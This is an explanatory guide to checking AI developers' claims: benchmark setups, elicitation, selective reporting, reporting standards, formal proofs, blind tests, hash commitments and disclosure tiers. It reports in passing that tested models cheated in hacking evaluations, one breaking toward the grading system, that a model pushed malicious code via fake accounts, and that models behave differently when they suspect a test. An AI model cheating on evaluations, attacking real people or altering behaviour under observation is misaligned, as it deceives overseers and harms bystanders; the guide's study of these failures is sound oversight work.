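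The first step in corroborating the story is to trace it to its origin. Daily Sabah, IBTimes UK and Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* repeat the Axios report, so they add almost no independent support. The report's sources could have the same problem if many of them heard about one alarming test from the same colleague. A reporter can ask each source what they witnessed and whether documents support it.

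The companies' responses do little to confirm or refute the sources' account. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe and that the company might hold back releases. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Neither statement disputes the account, but companies often avoid arguing with anonymous critics. Actions that go against a company's own interests are more persuasive. Business Today reports that Anthropic delayed the initial training of a recent model to strengthen security, although the aim may have been to prevent the model's theft rather than its escape. OpenAI's admission about Hugging Face is stronger corroboration, because it confirms that at least one company had lost control of models during a test.

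Regulators and legislators with the necessary powers can demand the records of a specific test and question employees who are legally protected. After the Axios report, Representative Greg Casar of Texas said the public deserved to hear from the employees directly. Their testimony would be most useful alongside the records, which could reveal errors in the employees' accounts as well as the company's.

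### Questions to ask about a testimonial

- Who chose this report, and from how many? A random sample deserves far more weight than the seller's favorites.
- What did the person count or record, and what did they compare it with?
- Is the effect large compared with the ordinary ups and downs of the work?
- Which version did they use, for how long and on what kind of task?
- What do they stand to gain or lose by speaking? Praise from a competitor or criticism from a shareholder is worth more than the reverse.
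- Could someone else repeat the test or inspect the records?
- If several people agree, did each of them see it independently?

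## Reading a developer's report when the methods are withheld

A system card usually deserves more weight than a page of testimonials because it reports tests. But many cards give a score without the details a reader needs to interpret it. Such omissions widen the range of results consistent with the published score, though they aren't evidence of dishonesty. A reader can often work out how far the range widens and in which direction.

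Whether to worry that a score is too high or too low depends on the claim. A company that sells a coding assistant benefits from a high score, while a company that says its model can't help build a weapon benefits from a low one. The same testing choice can therefore make one claim look stronger and the other look weaker.

A system card might say, "The model solved 20% of the tasks in our expert virology test, below our threshold for concern." Nearly every part of that sentence leaves something out.

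### The model and the questions

The model described in a developer's report may not be the one the public gets. In 2025 Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 model in Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which people compare two chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. According to BetaKit, this version differed from the one Meta released, and Meta had optimized it to appeal to human voters. LM Arena, which runs the ranking, said Meta's conduct "did not match what we expect from model providers".

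In safety tests, the usual risk is that refusals lower the score. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) warn in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that some developers report results only for models with safeguards on, and that attackers may later bypass those safeguards.

The phrase "the tasks" can be just as unclear. In its 2025 report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic gave results for 33 private questions about biological weapons. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) point out in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* that readers couldn't tell whether the questions tested memory for facts or the ability to plan. One sample question, redacted if necessary, would have helped. A test of 33 questions is also imprecise. If a model gets half right, the 95% margin of error is about 17 percentage points either way.

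Developers sometimes run only part of a benchmark. OpenAI tested several models on 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems. If a model solves 60% of the 477, its score on all 500 would be between 57%, if it failed all the missing tasks, and 62%, if it solved them all. A reader can work out these limits only if the developer says how many tasks it left out.

The model may also have seen some of the questions during training. If it remembers the answers to 15% of them and can solve half of the rest, it will score about 58% instead of 50%. This inflates a capability claim. In a weapons test, the higher score would make the model look more dangerous, so ignoring the problem doesn't help a developer's safety claim.

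### The setup and the number of attempts

Testers need software to connect a model to a test. This software, called a harness, determines which tools the model can use and what it remembers from one step to the next.

Results on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of simple games, show how much the harness can matter. The games come without stated rules or goals, so the player has to discover both. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). It used a harness adapted to OpenAI's models. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that it scored 70.3% with the standard harness.

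ARC Prize, the organization behind the benchmark, explained the difference in September in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it selects. The adapted harness preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes how OpenAI used two similar settings in its own earlier test of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

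| Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted to the provider |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | No score given |

When GPT-6 Astra came out, many people compared its 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, a gap of 92 points. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, notes that the two figures come from different setups, and that The Next Web, which published the article, had made the same mistake. The gap is 55 points if both models use the standard setup and 62 if both use OpenAI's settings.

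The article's title is overstated, though. Similar settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score only to 38.3%, so the newer model must account for much of the improvement. The higher score didn't come from a bigger budget either, since GPT-6 Astra's best adapted run cost less than its best standard run ($18,817 versus $26,098).

François Chollet, who devised the benchmark, objects to harnesses built specifically for it but accepts general settings that any customer can use. He thinks companies may use different settings "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported". This seems right, since a customer who will use OpenAI's settings should care about the adapted score, while someone comparing companies needs the standard one, on which Claude Fable 5.2 leads. For a safety claim, the higher score is more relevant because attackers will use whatever setup works best.

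The number of attempts can change a score just as much. If a model has a 20% chance of solving each task on any attempt, and its attempts are independent, it will on average solve 89% of tasks at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.8¹⁰). But if it always solves one task in five and never solves the others, its score after ten attempts is still 20%. The ten-attempt score behind the invented system card will usually be between those two figures.

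The relevant figure depends on how people will use the model. A hacker can see whether a break-in worked and needs only one success. A patient who asks about a drug dose gets one answer and may not know whether it is right. A product that has to work every time must meet a stricter standard, since a model that is right 95% of the time gets ten answers in a row right only about 60% of the time.

### Why a weak test flatters a safety claim

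A low score supports a safety claim only if a determined attacker couldn't have gotten a much higher one. Testers may give the model too few tools, let it stop too early, or reject correct answers because of their format. Real users can fix these problems, so weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is.

Outsiders have found signs of this at leading companies. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) compares scores on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. Anthropic got 0.21 from Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 from Sonnet 3.7, but METR had gotten 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6. The difference between METR's and Anthropic's scores for Sonnet 3.6 was ten times the difference Anthropic found between the two models. Google DeepMind originally reported about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated the score to allow several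 attempts and got about 0.72.

Stein-Perlman calls these examples cherry-picked. Anthropic had said its scores were not directly comparable with METR's but didn't explain why, so readers couldn't tell whether the difference came from poor elicitation or from something harmless.

The best reports now state the test conditions, as Anthropic did for its virus-shell test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, found that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra could take over Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defenses. In December 2026, it published a long list of the conditions for that test.

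Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI tested the models with their safeguards disabled, on a network with automated protection but no human defenders. A misconfigured router also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. But AISI said that a larger budget, better software around the model or help from a person could improve the results.

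AISI described its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That is a fair description of the models' general hacking ability, but not of their success against a well-defended company, because the router error and the lack of defenders made this network easier to attack. Readers can make this distinction because AISI disclosed both the conditions that helped the models and those that held them back.

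Budgets also go out of date quickly. In a different set of hacking tests earlier in 2026, AISI limited models to 2.5 million tokens so that it could compare results over time. According to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*, AISI acknowledged that the limit lowered success rates. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. Under the earlier limit, that run would have ended after about 3% of its tokens, and AISI would have recorded a failure.

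### Baselines, scoring and thresholds

A model's score of 20% on a test could be alarming if experts get 15%, or reassuring if they get 90%. In its 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind compared the model's chemistry and biology scores only with those of earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that the model had improved but not how it compared with people.

Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other publications. The model beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. One of these comparisons is unfair to the experts because they took a harder version of the test. Even so, a reader who saw the human scores would probably have been much more worried than one who saw only the original chart.

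The test with two versions was the Virology Capabilities Test, which tests whether people or models can troubleshoot laboratory procedures. OpenAI used the easier version, which has one correct choice per question, for its o3 model. Both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%, which suggested that OpenAI had made no progress in this area. SecureBio, which developed the test, later gave both models the version it recommends, in which they had to identify every correct choice, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. OpenAI couldn't have followed SecureBio's recommendation, which was published after OpenAI's report, but it could have warned readers that an easier format might hide a difference between the models.

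Grading can introduce errors too, especially when another AI model does it. If the grader accepts all the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones, a model that solves 20% of the tasks will score 28%. Developers should therefore report how often the grader agreed with human experts.

Models can also earn points without doing the task. Constantin (2026) reports, in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, that AISI found cheating by all five leading models it checked in hacking tests. AISI treats its counts as lower bounds because its monitoring software may have missed some cases. In one test that AISI had accidentally made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the evaluation system.

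Undetected cheating by a model inflates its score. But testers who mark every cheating run as a failure may underestimate the danger, since breaking into a grading system takes hacking skill. The report should describe how the testers looked for cheating and how they counted it.

The invented card also describes the result as "below our threshold" without giving the threshold. Stein-Perlman found the same problem in OpenAI's report on o3. The model matched or beat experts on three of four biology tests, yet OpenAI concluded that it fell just short of the company's "high" risk level and didn't say what result would have changed that conclusion.

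Reading the previous model's report also helps. In its report on Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic said that one biology benchmark was no longer hard enough to rule out danger. In the next report, it said that its new models were below the threshold on that benchmark but left out the warning.

### Results that never appear

A developer can fully describe every test it publishes and still mislead readers by leaving other tests out, as happened with antidepressants. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 paper by researchers at the AI company Cohere and several universities, examined this problem on Chatbot Arena. According to BetaKit, the paper found that Meta privately tested 27 versions of Llama 4 before its release. The researchers also say that LM Arena let leading companies withdraw the scores of versions that did poorly.

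Suppose all 27 versions were equally good. Their scores would still vary by chance, typically by an amount called the standard error. On average, the best of 27 scores will be about two standard errors too high. If the standard error is 10 points, the company gains about 20 points by picking the highest-scoring version. With three versions, it would gain only about 8.

The actual advantage may have been smaller. The versions probably differed in quality, and if so, some of the winner's lead was genuine. A company can also remove the effect by testing the chosen version again with new voters and publishing only the second score.

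LM Arena denied treating some companies unfairly, said the paper contained factual errors, and said its policy on pre-release testing had been public for some time. Cohere competes with the companies the paper criticized, and its own model was ranked 19th. But none of this changes the arithmetic, and the paper's proposals to limit private versions and ban withdrawals would make the ranking easier to interpret. A reader can ask any developer how many versions it tested and whether it retested the winner.

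Selection can also happen after a developer or tester publishes its results. The Jakarta Post reported that GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in just over five hours, while Help Net Security gave the median time as 15.4 hours. The shorter time may be from the fastest run. Reports can also change. OpenAI revised five published metrics after launching GPT-6 Astra, so it's worth saving a copy of a system card on the day it appears.

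### What a full report would contain

McCaslin and colleagues developed a checklist called STREAM, short for A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. The first version covers benchmarks related to chemical and biological weapons, though most of it would suit other tests. It has 28 criteria, but some are alternatives, so at most 23 apply to any one test.

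| Part of the report | What STREAM asks for |
|---|---|
| Relevance | The threat in question, the results that would indicate or rule out a dangerous ability, and a sample question with an answer |
| Test and scoring | The number and type of questions, the origin of the grading rules, and how well graders agreed |
| Elicitation | The exact model version, the safeguards in place, and the techniques used to get the best performance |
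| Performance | Representative scores, their uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline | Who the human participants were and how they scored, or a reason for using another comparison |
| Interpretation | The conclusion, what would have disproved it, a forecast for future models, the time allowed for review, and any disagreements |

The last row goes well beyond what most companies publish. If a developer commits in advance to a result that would disprove its conclusion, it can't change the threshold later without being noticed. The time allowed for review also matters, because a team with two days to interpret the results is more likely to miss a mistake than one with a month.

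Some of these details could help an attacker. STREAM lets the developer leave those out of the public report if it shows them to an independent body, such as AISI, and publishes a statement from that body. STREAM doesn't assess the quality of the test, so a developer could meet every criterion with a bad one, though readers would have the information to see that it was bad.

STREAM depends on developers to fill it in. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) instead assemble a record for each published result automatically from existing databases. They reviewed 52 papers and interviewed evaluators, engineers and policy specialists to decide what a record should contain. Each record must identify the exact test behind a number. For example, GPT-5's reported score of 0.994 on the mathematics benchmark MATH is its accuracy on the advanced section of one version, MATH-500.

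Each card then shows whether settings needed to repeat the test are missing, how complete the documentation is, whether the developer or an outsider reported the result, and whether differences in setup could make two scores impossible to compare. A partly completed card is still useful, which matters because most of the information is usually missing.

### How much developers disclose

Reed and colleagues assessed three reports from spring 2025 against STREAM: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of the three researchers assessed the report independently, and then all three discussed the disagreements. They also sent their assessments to the companies for comment.

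Of the 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met somewhere in the three reports, 8 of them fully. No report even partly met the other 7, which included giving sample questions, describing elicitation in full and stating what would disprove the conclusion. No company came close to combining the best practices from all three reports in any single test. The best-documented test at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria in the o3 report, 11 of 23 in the Opus 4 report and 5 of 19 in the Gemini report.

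The three companies published their reports before STREAM existed, so they could not have written them to fit it. But Reed and colleagues chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available, and other companies had disclosed less. The researchers had also helped write STREAM, which could have influenced their judgments, though they gave the companies a chance to object.

In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury applied a stricter test by examining whether an outsider could verify a claim using only the information published with it. The audit assessed 61 claims in 16 public documents from 12 AI developers on six criteria. Only 21%, or about 13 claims, were directly verifiable. The most common problems were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test, and lack of access to what an outsider would need to repeat it. This was a small proof of concept with its own scoring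 system, and a claim that outsiders can't verify may still be true. But readers shouldn't assume that outsiders can check a number just because it appears in an official report.

Reuel and colleagues examined a much larger sample, about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the pairs of models and tests, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing. Only one organization had reported a score for 98.2% of the pairs. Where several organizations had reported scores for the same test, the scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

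The first figure may overstate the secrecy, because a developer could have published a setting that is missing from the databases. The disagreement between testers is harder to explain away, and it suggests that a reader who sees only one organization's score should expect another competent tester to get a noticeably different one.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by Stanford researchers, grades companies on a much wider range of topics, including their training data and how people use their models. A company could score well on many of these topics and still withhold the details of its weapons tests. Reports by outside auditors also have gaps. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports omit the auditors' backgrounds, conflicts of interest, and level of access to the model.

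### When the model recognizes the test

Even a report that meets every STREAM criterion describes only how a model behaved during tests, and a model that detects a test may behave differently in real use.

In its December 2026 post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, AISI reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 it had examined considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that many of the properties that help people oversee AI agents were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

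Suppose a model behaves well in 1,000 test runs. The rule of three would normally put an upper limit of about 0.3% on its failure rate. If a reader counts only the 4% of runs in which the model did not consider that it might be in a test, 40 runs are left and the limit rises to about 7%. This calculation is pessimistic because a model can consider the possibility without believing it or changing its behavior.

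Anthropic has tried to measure how often the suspicion affected behavior, using tools that examine the model's internal states. It found that in 43% of audit transcripts, Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and this influenced a substantive choice. The figures for Opus 5.5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 were 36%, 35% and 32%. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the system card gives little or no indication of how, or how much, these choices changed. That is a serious gap, because readers need to know whether the model would have behaved worse if it had thought the situation was real.

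Experts can disagree about why a model behaves well even when they have studied the same models. In July 2026, during one of AISI's hacking tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into software maintained by real people uninvolved in the test. Newer models behaved better in later experiments. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models realizing they were being evaluated.

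The same incident suggests that suspicion can also make a model behave worse. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that Mythos 5 often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were part of a simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

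A developer might dismiss bad behavior in a test by saying that the model thought nobody would get hurt. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating such behavior as important evidence of a problem, because a model that mistakes real people for simulated ones can harm them. Good behavior deserves less weight if the model suspected it was being tested, at least until the developer shows that the suspicion didn't affect its behavior.

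## Checking a claim without knowing the method

Outsiders can check some claims without knowing how a company got its result. If a company says it has found the two prime factors of a 300-digit number, it can publish them, and anyone can multiply them to check. A few important claims about AI can be checked the same way.

### Proofs that a computer can check

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results from an unreleased model, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture concerns systems of equations of the form *x* − *y* = *b*, in arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed number *p*, the way hours wrap around at 12 on a clock. According to the conjecture, even if some choice of values satisfies 99% of the equations in a large system, finding values that satisfy just 1% of them is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as thousands of well-known problems that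 nobody can solve efficiently.

The computer scientist Aaronson (2026) describes in *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz* how specialists then spent weeks working out why the proof works. Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, found the text almost impossible to read without AI help. But OpenAI had also published a version in Lean, a language in which every step of a proof is computer code. A small program called the kernel checks each step against the same fixed rules of logic, whether the step came from a person or a secret model.

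Only some of the 372 results came with a Lean version. OpenAI retracted one of the 372, on the Hodge conjecture, because of a sign error, the kind of mistake Lean's kernel catches.

On November 23, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP. For a 2×2 table of numbers, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. Computers can calculate determinants of large tables quickly. Anthropic's proof shows that calculating the permanent of an *n*×*n* table takes at least 2^(*c*(log *n*)^(4/3)) additions and multiplications, for some constant *c* (Computational Complexity, *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, 2026). This eventually exceeds any polynomial *n*ᵏ, which equals 2^(*k* log *n*), because (log *n*)^(4/3) outgrows any fixed multiple of log *n*.

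Anthropic said at the time that no human mathematician had checked the proof, according to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* reports that three independently written checking programs had accepted it. Acceptance by all three programs is better evidence than a quick reading by an expert.

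A person still has to check that the formal statement matches the theorem. In the Unique Games Conjecture, *p* must stay constant as the system of equations grows, and a formal version that let *p* grow too would be weaker. For the permanent, the reader has to check which numbers the statement covers, because in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, plus and minus are the same, so the permanent equals the determinant and is easy to calculate.

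Reading statements is much less work than reading proofs. For ten results that OpenAI published in August, noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) counts twelve formal statements to check instead of 249 pages.

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* treats unreviewed AI-written proofs as potentially malicious, because an author can cheat by skipping a step, adding a convenient assumption or changing what a symbol means. It recommends a tool called comparator. Someone trustworthy writes a "challenge" file containing the theorem's statement without a proof. The tool checks that the submitted statement and every definition it depends on match the challenge file, that the proof uses only permitted assumptions, and that several separate kernels (the programs that check proofs) accept it. The remaining risks include a mistake in the challenge file and a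 bug that all the kernels share.

An earlier run of Claude completed Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and the proof passed this comparison. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who was already formalizing the theorem, also looked for cheating because people had recently found bugs in Lean. He had an AI agent flag every line that was neither a definition nor a proof, which left about 100 of some 13 million lines.

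### What a valid proof leaves unknown

A valid proof establishes the theorem but reveals little about the system that produced it. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* gives a total computing cost of roughly $2,000 for the August results. The programmer Willison (2026) read the announcement as meaning $2,000 per result. The proofs are valid either way, but someone who used the wrong figure to budget for similar work could be off by a factor of ten. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), OpenAI said in September that its proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, had cost "millions of dollars" and used roughly 10,000 agents. Outsiders can't confirm either figure from the proof.

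Outsiders also can't see failed attempts. Willison noticed that OpenAI hadn't said how many problems its model failed to solve in August. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes a comment by Noam Brown of OpenAI acknowledging that there were some. For the October release, Aaronson first wrote that the model had tried about 8,000 problems and solved 5%, then corrected this to about 4,000 and 10% after readers objected. The corrected figure is still secondhand, and a customer can't use it to predict how the model will do on their own problem without knowing how OpenAI chose the 4,000.

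The amount of human help is also hard to establish. Anthropic says its staff wrote no mathematics for the Fermat proof and no Lean beyond the one-line goal, though they sometimes commented on priorities. Readers can't confirm this from the finished code. Similarly, when OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced gold-medal scores on the 2025 International Math Olympiad, its president said the organization could not validate how much computing power was used, whether humans were involved or whether the results were reproducible, according to Today Headline's *Mathematicians Question AI Performance at International Math Olympiad*.

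A Lean check also doesn't show whether a result is new. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), an OpenAI executive said in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had instead found solutions that were already published. The executive's claim would have been wrong even if those solutions had passed a Lean check.

### Blind tests of a secret device

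When a product doesn't provide its own proof, a buyer can test it on cases where the buyer knows the answer and the operator doesn't. Such a test would have exposed the ADE 651, a handheld wand with a swiveling antenna that was supposed to point toward explosives. A British company sold the wands to Iraq and other countries for up to $60,000 each, and Iraqi guards used them at checkpoints. They had no working detector. An English court convicted the seller, James McCormick, of fraud in 2013 and sentenced him to ten years.

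A simple test of a wand said to detect explosives needs four identical boxes and a small amount of explosive. One person rolls a die to choose a box, hides the explosive in it and leaves. A second person, who doesn't know which box it is in, brings in the operator, who uses the wand to pick a box. This makes the test double-blind, since nobody present can give the answer away. Before the test begins, the seller should agree to the conditions and the pass mark, and try the wand with the explosive in plain view. Otherwise the seller can blame a failure on the weather or the operator.

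In 20 rounds, a useless wand will find the explosive five times on average. It has about a 4% chance of finding it nine or more times, and a 1.4% chance of ten or more. A wand that works 90% of the time should find it about 18 times, so the buyer can tell the two apart in an afternoon without opening the case.

Long before the Iraqi purchases, Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research center, ran double-blind tests of two similar devices, a supposed detector of hidden people in 1998 and the MOLE in 2002. Neither did better than chance. In 2010 Thailand tested the GT200, another wand of this type, which succeeded in 4 of 20 trials.

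Users kept praising the wands partly because bombs are rare. Suppose one car in 10,000 carries a bomb, and the wand points at one car in 20 at random. The guards will wave through about 9,500 of every 10,000 cars, nearly all of them harmless, so the wand will seem right about 95% of the time. It will also miss 95% of the bombs, but the guards at any one checkpoint may never learn that they let one through. Small, unconscious hand movements can also swing the antenna, so a guard who already suspected a driver might tilt the wand, find a weapon and credit the wand. Some officials also had a financial motive to defend the wands, and Iraq jailed a general for corruption over the purchase.

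A buyer can test an AI monitor that watches for rare attacks by hiding known attacks among ordinary requests and counting both the misses and the false alarms. As with benchmarks, the result applies only to attacks like the ones the buyer planted.

### Committing to a document without showing it

A company sometimes has evidence that it can't publish yet. A cryptographic commitment lets it prove later that it had a particular document all along:

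1. The company writes the document and adds a long random string, so that nobody can work out the contents by testing likely guesses.
2. It runs the file through a public hash function, such as SHA-3, which turns any file into a short code. Changing one comma produces a completely different code.
3. It publishes the code, called a hash, where others can record the date.
4. When secrecy is no longer necessary, it publishes the file.
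5. Anyone can run the same function on the file and compare the result with the old hash.

This works because nobody knows a practical way to recover a file from its SHA-3 hash or to make two files with the same hash. The first property keeps the document secret, and the second stops the company from replacing it later.

Anthropic used this method in April 2026, when it announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws. Software maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws, so publishing the rest would have helped attackers. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, instead published hashes of documents describing several unpatched flaws, including one in software that separates customers' programs on shared computers. They promised to release each document within 135 days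 of Anthropic reporting the flaw to the people affected.

A hash doesn't show whether a document is true or useful. Carlini and colleagues point out that the committed files "could be empty". Even if a file describes a real flaw, the hash doesn't show that Mythos found the flaw without human help.

By November 2, Anthropic (2026) had listed 7,349 hashes on a public ledger. The commitment dates come from the company's own records and can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the hash. A reader who wants independent proof of timing therefore needs a dated copy of the ledger saved by someone else.

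Showing that the flaws are real takes other evidence. Security firms working with Anthropic had confirmed 94.2% of the 6,376 findings they reviewed. Maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 flaws reported to them, and those patches are stronger evidence because the maintainers don't work for Anthropic. The unpatched reports may still be correct, since writing patches takes time.

A dishonest company could also commit to two opposite predictions and reveal only the correct one. Anthropic's ledger makes this harder by keeping withdrawn entries visible, so readers can count the commitments the company never revealed. AI developers could use the same system for safety tests by publishing a hash of the test plan and danger threshold before running the model. Readers could later check whether the developer had changed the threshold, even if the plan had to stay secret for a year.

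### Hidden questions and proofs of a score

A tester can keep questions secret so that developers can't train a model on them. The US government similarly tests sealed face-recognition software on hidden images. Large AI models are harder to test this way because they usually run on the developer's computers, and the tester has to send the questions there.

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, describe a mutual privacy problem in which the developer wants to protect its model and the tester wants to protect the questions. They say this was one reason OpenAI's o3 was tested only on the "semi-private" version of the reasoning test ARC-AGI and not the fully hidden one. The tester also can't be sure that the model being tested is the one customers will get. For example, the Llama 4 model that was tested differed from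 the one released.

Special hardware can address both problems. The model and the questions go into a protected part of a computer that the operator isn't supposed to be able to read. The hardware computes a hash of the model and test software, runs the test, and signs a statement linking that hash to the score. Outsiders can check the signature without seeing the model. This process, called attestation, adds little to the cost of running a model on chips that support it. But the developer often owns the computer, and in October 2025 researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing under $1,000 to extract secret keys from some of these systems. Attestation is therefore more convincing when someone other than the developer controls physical access to the computer.

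A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust the chip. The developer commits to its model with something like a hash, then proves mathematically that this model gave the stated answers, without revealing the model. Producing the proof takes a lot of extra computation. A 2024 system called zkLLM took up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). At that rate, proving one run for each of GPQA's 448 questions would take nearly five days. Leading models are far larger and may write thousands of words before answering, so this method is currently more practical for small models or random spot checks.

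Neither method shows that the test was any good, and a developer can still publish only its best run unless the tester controls the number of runs.

### What outsiders can verify

| Claim | What outsiders can verify | What they can't verify this way |
|---|---|---|
| The model proved a theorem | The proof, and whether its formal statement matches the theorem | Cost, failed attempts and human help |
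| The model found a software flaw | The flaw, by reproducing it after publication | How many false reports came with it |
| The product detects attacks | Misses and false alarms in a blind test | Performance on new kinds of attack |
| The company had a document by a certain date | Whether the document matches a hash that others saved then | Whether the document is true |
| A named model got a certain score | The link between the model and the score, with attestation | Whether the test was good, or how many other runs there were |
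| The model won't help build a weapon | A failure, if someone finds one | That there are no failures left to find |
| The company's internal models are under control | Very little without access | The models' behavior and the company's response |

Most safety claims belong with the last two rows because they say that something won't happen. Such claims can sometimes be proved. VP ≠ VNP rules out infinitely many possible shortcuts, and mathematicians can be certain of it because "permanent" and "addition" have exact definitions.

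Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* gives the example of a short round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden, which Keld Helsgaun found in March 2003. Anyone with the map data could add up its length, but proving that no shorter route existed took another fourteen months and the equivalent of about 85 years on one computer. The proof was possible because the map didn't change and the researchers knew exactly what counted as a route. Nobody has a complete, fixed list of what people might ask an AI model to do, or an exact definition of "severe harm".

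Companies can still make parts of a safety claim checkable. If AISI published a hash of the model it tested, and the developer's servers attested to which model they were running, customers could confirm that they were using the model AISI tested. They would still need to know whether AISI's tests were any good.

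## Deciding what must be disclosed and to whom

A company that can't publish evidence can show it to approved reviewers under confidentiality, which is called controlled disclosure. If it can't do that either, it can withhold the evidence and claim less. AI developers in the United States used to make this choice almost entirely by themselves. California law has restricted that choice since January 2026, and laws in New York and Illinois will do so from 2027. The European Union's disclosure rules send most of the evidence to a regulator rather than to the public.

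### Three tiers of disclosure

Vishwarupe and colleagues turn this choice into a rule for conference papers, which would also suit a regulator or a large buyer.

| Tier | When it applies | What the company provides | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Publication wouldn't materially increase misuse, security, privacy or legal risks | Prompts, code, scoring rules, model version and instructions for rerunning the test | Any conclusion the results justify |
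| Controlled | Publication would be risky, but confidential review is possible | The evidence, to reviewers; a summary, the reasons for redactions and a statement on the review, to the public | A strong but qualified conclusion |
| Restricted | Even confidential review isn't possible | A public statement of the claim and of why nobody can review the evidence | Background information only |

Evidence belongs in the public tier unless the company can justify moving it. If evidence is in the restricted tier, the company has to narrow its claim accordingly, which Vishwarupe and colleagues call right-scaling. The company may still describe what it saw, but it can't use evidence that nobody may examine to argue that a model is below a danger threshold, has adequate safeguards or is ready for release.

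Their hypothetical weapons-safety paper makes one claim in each tier. Anyone can rerun the test behind the model's refusal rate on a public set of prompts. A confidential panel receives the claim that the model is below the danger threshold on 2,400 secret prompts. The paper also mentions 90 days of monitoring without an escalating incident as background.

The panel accepts the threshold claim but adds caveats. One is that the AI judge disagreed with most human graders on about 8% of a 200-prompt sample. If that rate held for all 2,400 prompts, the judge would have misgraded about 190 answers. Readers would know to ask whether that was enough to push the result over the threshold, though they couldn't tell for themselves.

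Right-scaling is a good rule because it puts the burden of secrecy on the company that wants it. It should seldom be necessary for weapons tests, because governments already employ people with clearance to handle nuclear and biological secrets. A company that says nobody can review its evidence therefore needs an unusually good explanation.

### Gaming, reviewers and cost

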